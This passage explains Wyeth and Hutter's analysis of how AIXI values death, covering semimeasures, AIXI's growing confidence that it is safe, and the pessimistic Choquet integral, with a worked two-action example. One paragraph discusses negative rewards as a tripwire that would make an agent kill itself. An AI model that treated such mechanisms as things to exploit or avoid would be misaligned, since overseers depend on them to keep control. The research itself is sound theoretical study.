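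Because AIXI learns only from histories that it survives, it becomes increasingly confident that it is safe. A risky environment has a safe version, in which the probabilities of the observations are scaled up to add to 1 so that death never happens. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives the safe version more weight relative to the risky one. Only its death could favour the risky version, and it learns nothing after dying. For computable environments, researchers have proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the actions it takes, even if the true chance does not. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

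They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, since an agent that prefers to die would kill itself once it became able to. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to kill itself is a serious design problem.

**The pessimistic integral**

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death. A program that stops printing may just be a failed prediction. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that the semimeasure stands for every ordinary distribution that shares out the missing probability among possible continuations. They then evaluate a policy by the lowest expected utility that any of these distributions gives. For a non-negative utility this equals the Choquet integral,

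∫ ν(U ≥ x) dx, with x running from 0 upwards,

where ν(U ≥ x) is the semimeasure of the histories with a utility of at least x. For an ordinary probability distribution, this formula gives the usual expected value. For a semimeasure, the worst distribution gives all the missing probability after h_n to the continuations with the lowest utility. The integral therefore scores a history that breaks off after h_n at the lowest utility still possible.

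A designer gets the same value for dying by using the lowest utility still possible as the running estimate. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever. The lowest utility still possible is then the amount already collected, and the integral equals the standard value with zero reward after death.

Their earlier two-action example, in which action 2 pays twice as much as action 1 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first, does not meet this condition, because its possible rewards are 1 and 2. With zero reward after death, always choosing 1 was the better policy. Under the Choquet integral, death pays 1 at every later step, the lowest reward that a living agent can receive. This is equivalent to paying 1 in advance and then giving a reward of 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. Always choosing 2 now has the value

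1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3,

because the agent receives the reward at step t with probability (1/2)^t and weight (1/2)^t. The ranking of the two policies reverses. If death instead scores the highest utility still possible, the corresponding rewards are −1 and 0 after an advance payment of 2:

| Value of dying | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
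| Amount already collected | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility still possible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Highest utility still possible | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three reward functions are bounded and represent the same utility on infinite histories. In this example, the pessimistic integral makes the agent less cautious than the standard value does, because zero reward is worse than anything that can happen while the interaction continues. Even in the first row, the agent's caution depends on the size of the risk. If action 2 ends the interaction with probability q, always choosing 2 is worth 2(1−q)/(1+q), which is more than 1 whenever q is below 1/3.

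A technical advantage of the Choquet integral is that a program can approximate it from below whenever programs can approximate the utility and the semimeasure from below. The standard value can lack this property when rewards may be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to scale the remaining probabilities up to 1 instead. In the two-action example, that would remove death, and always choosing 2 would be worth 2.
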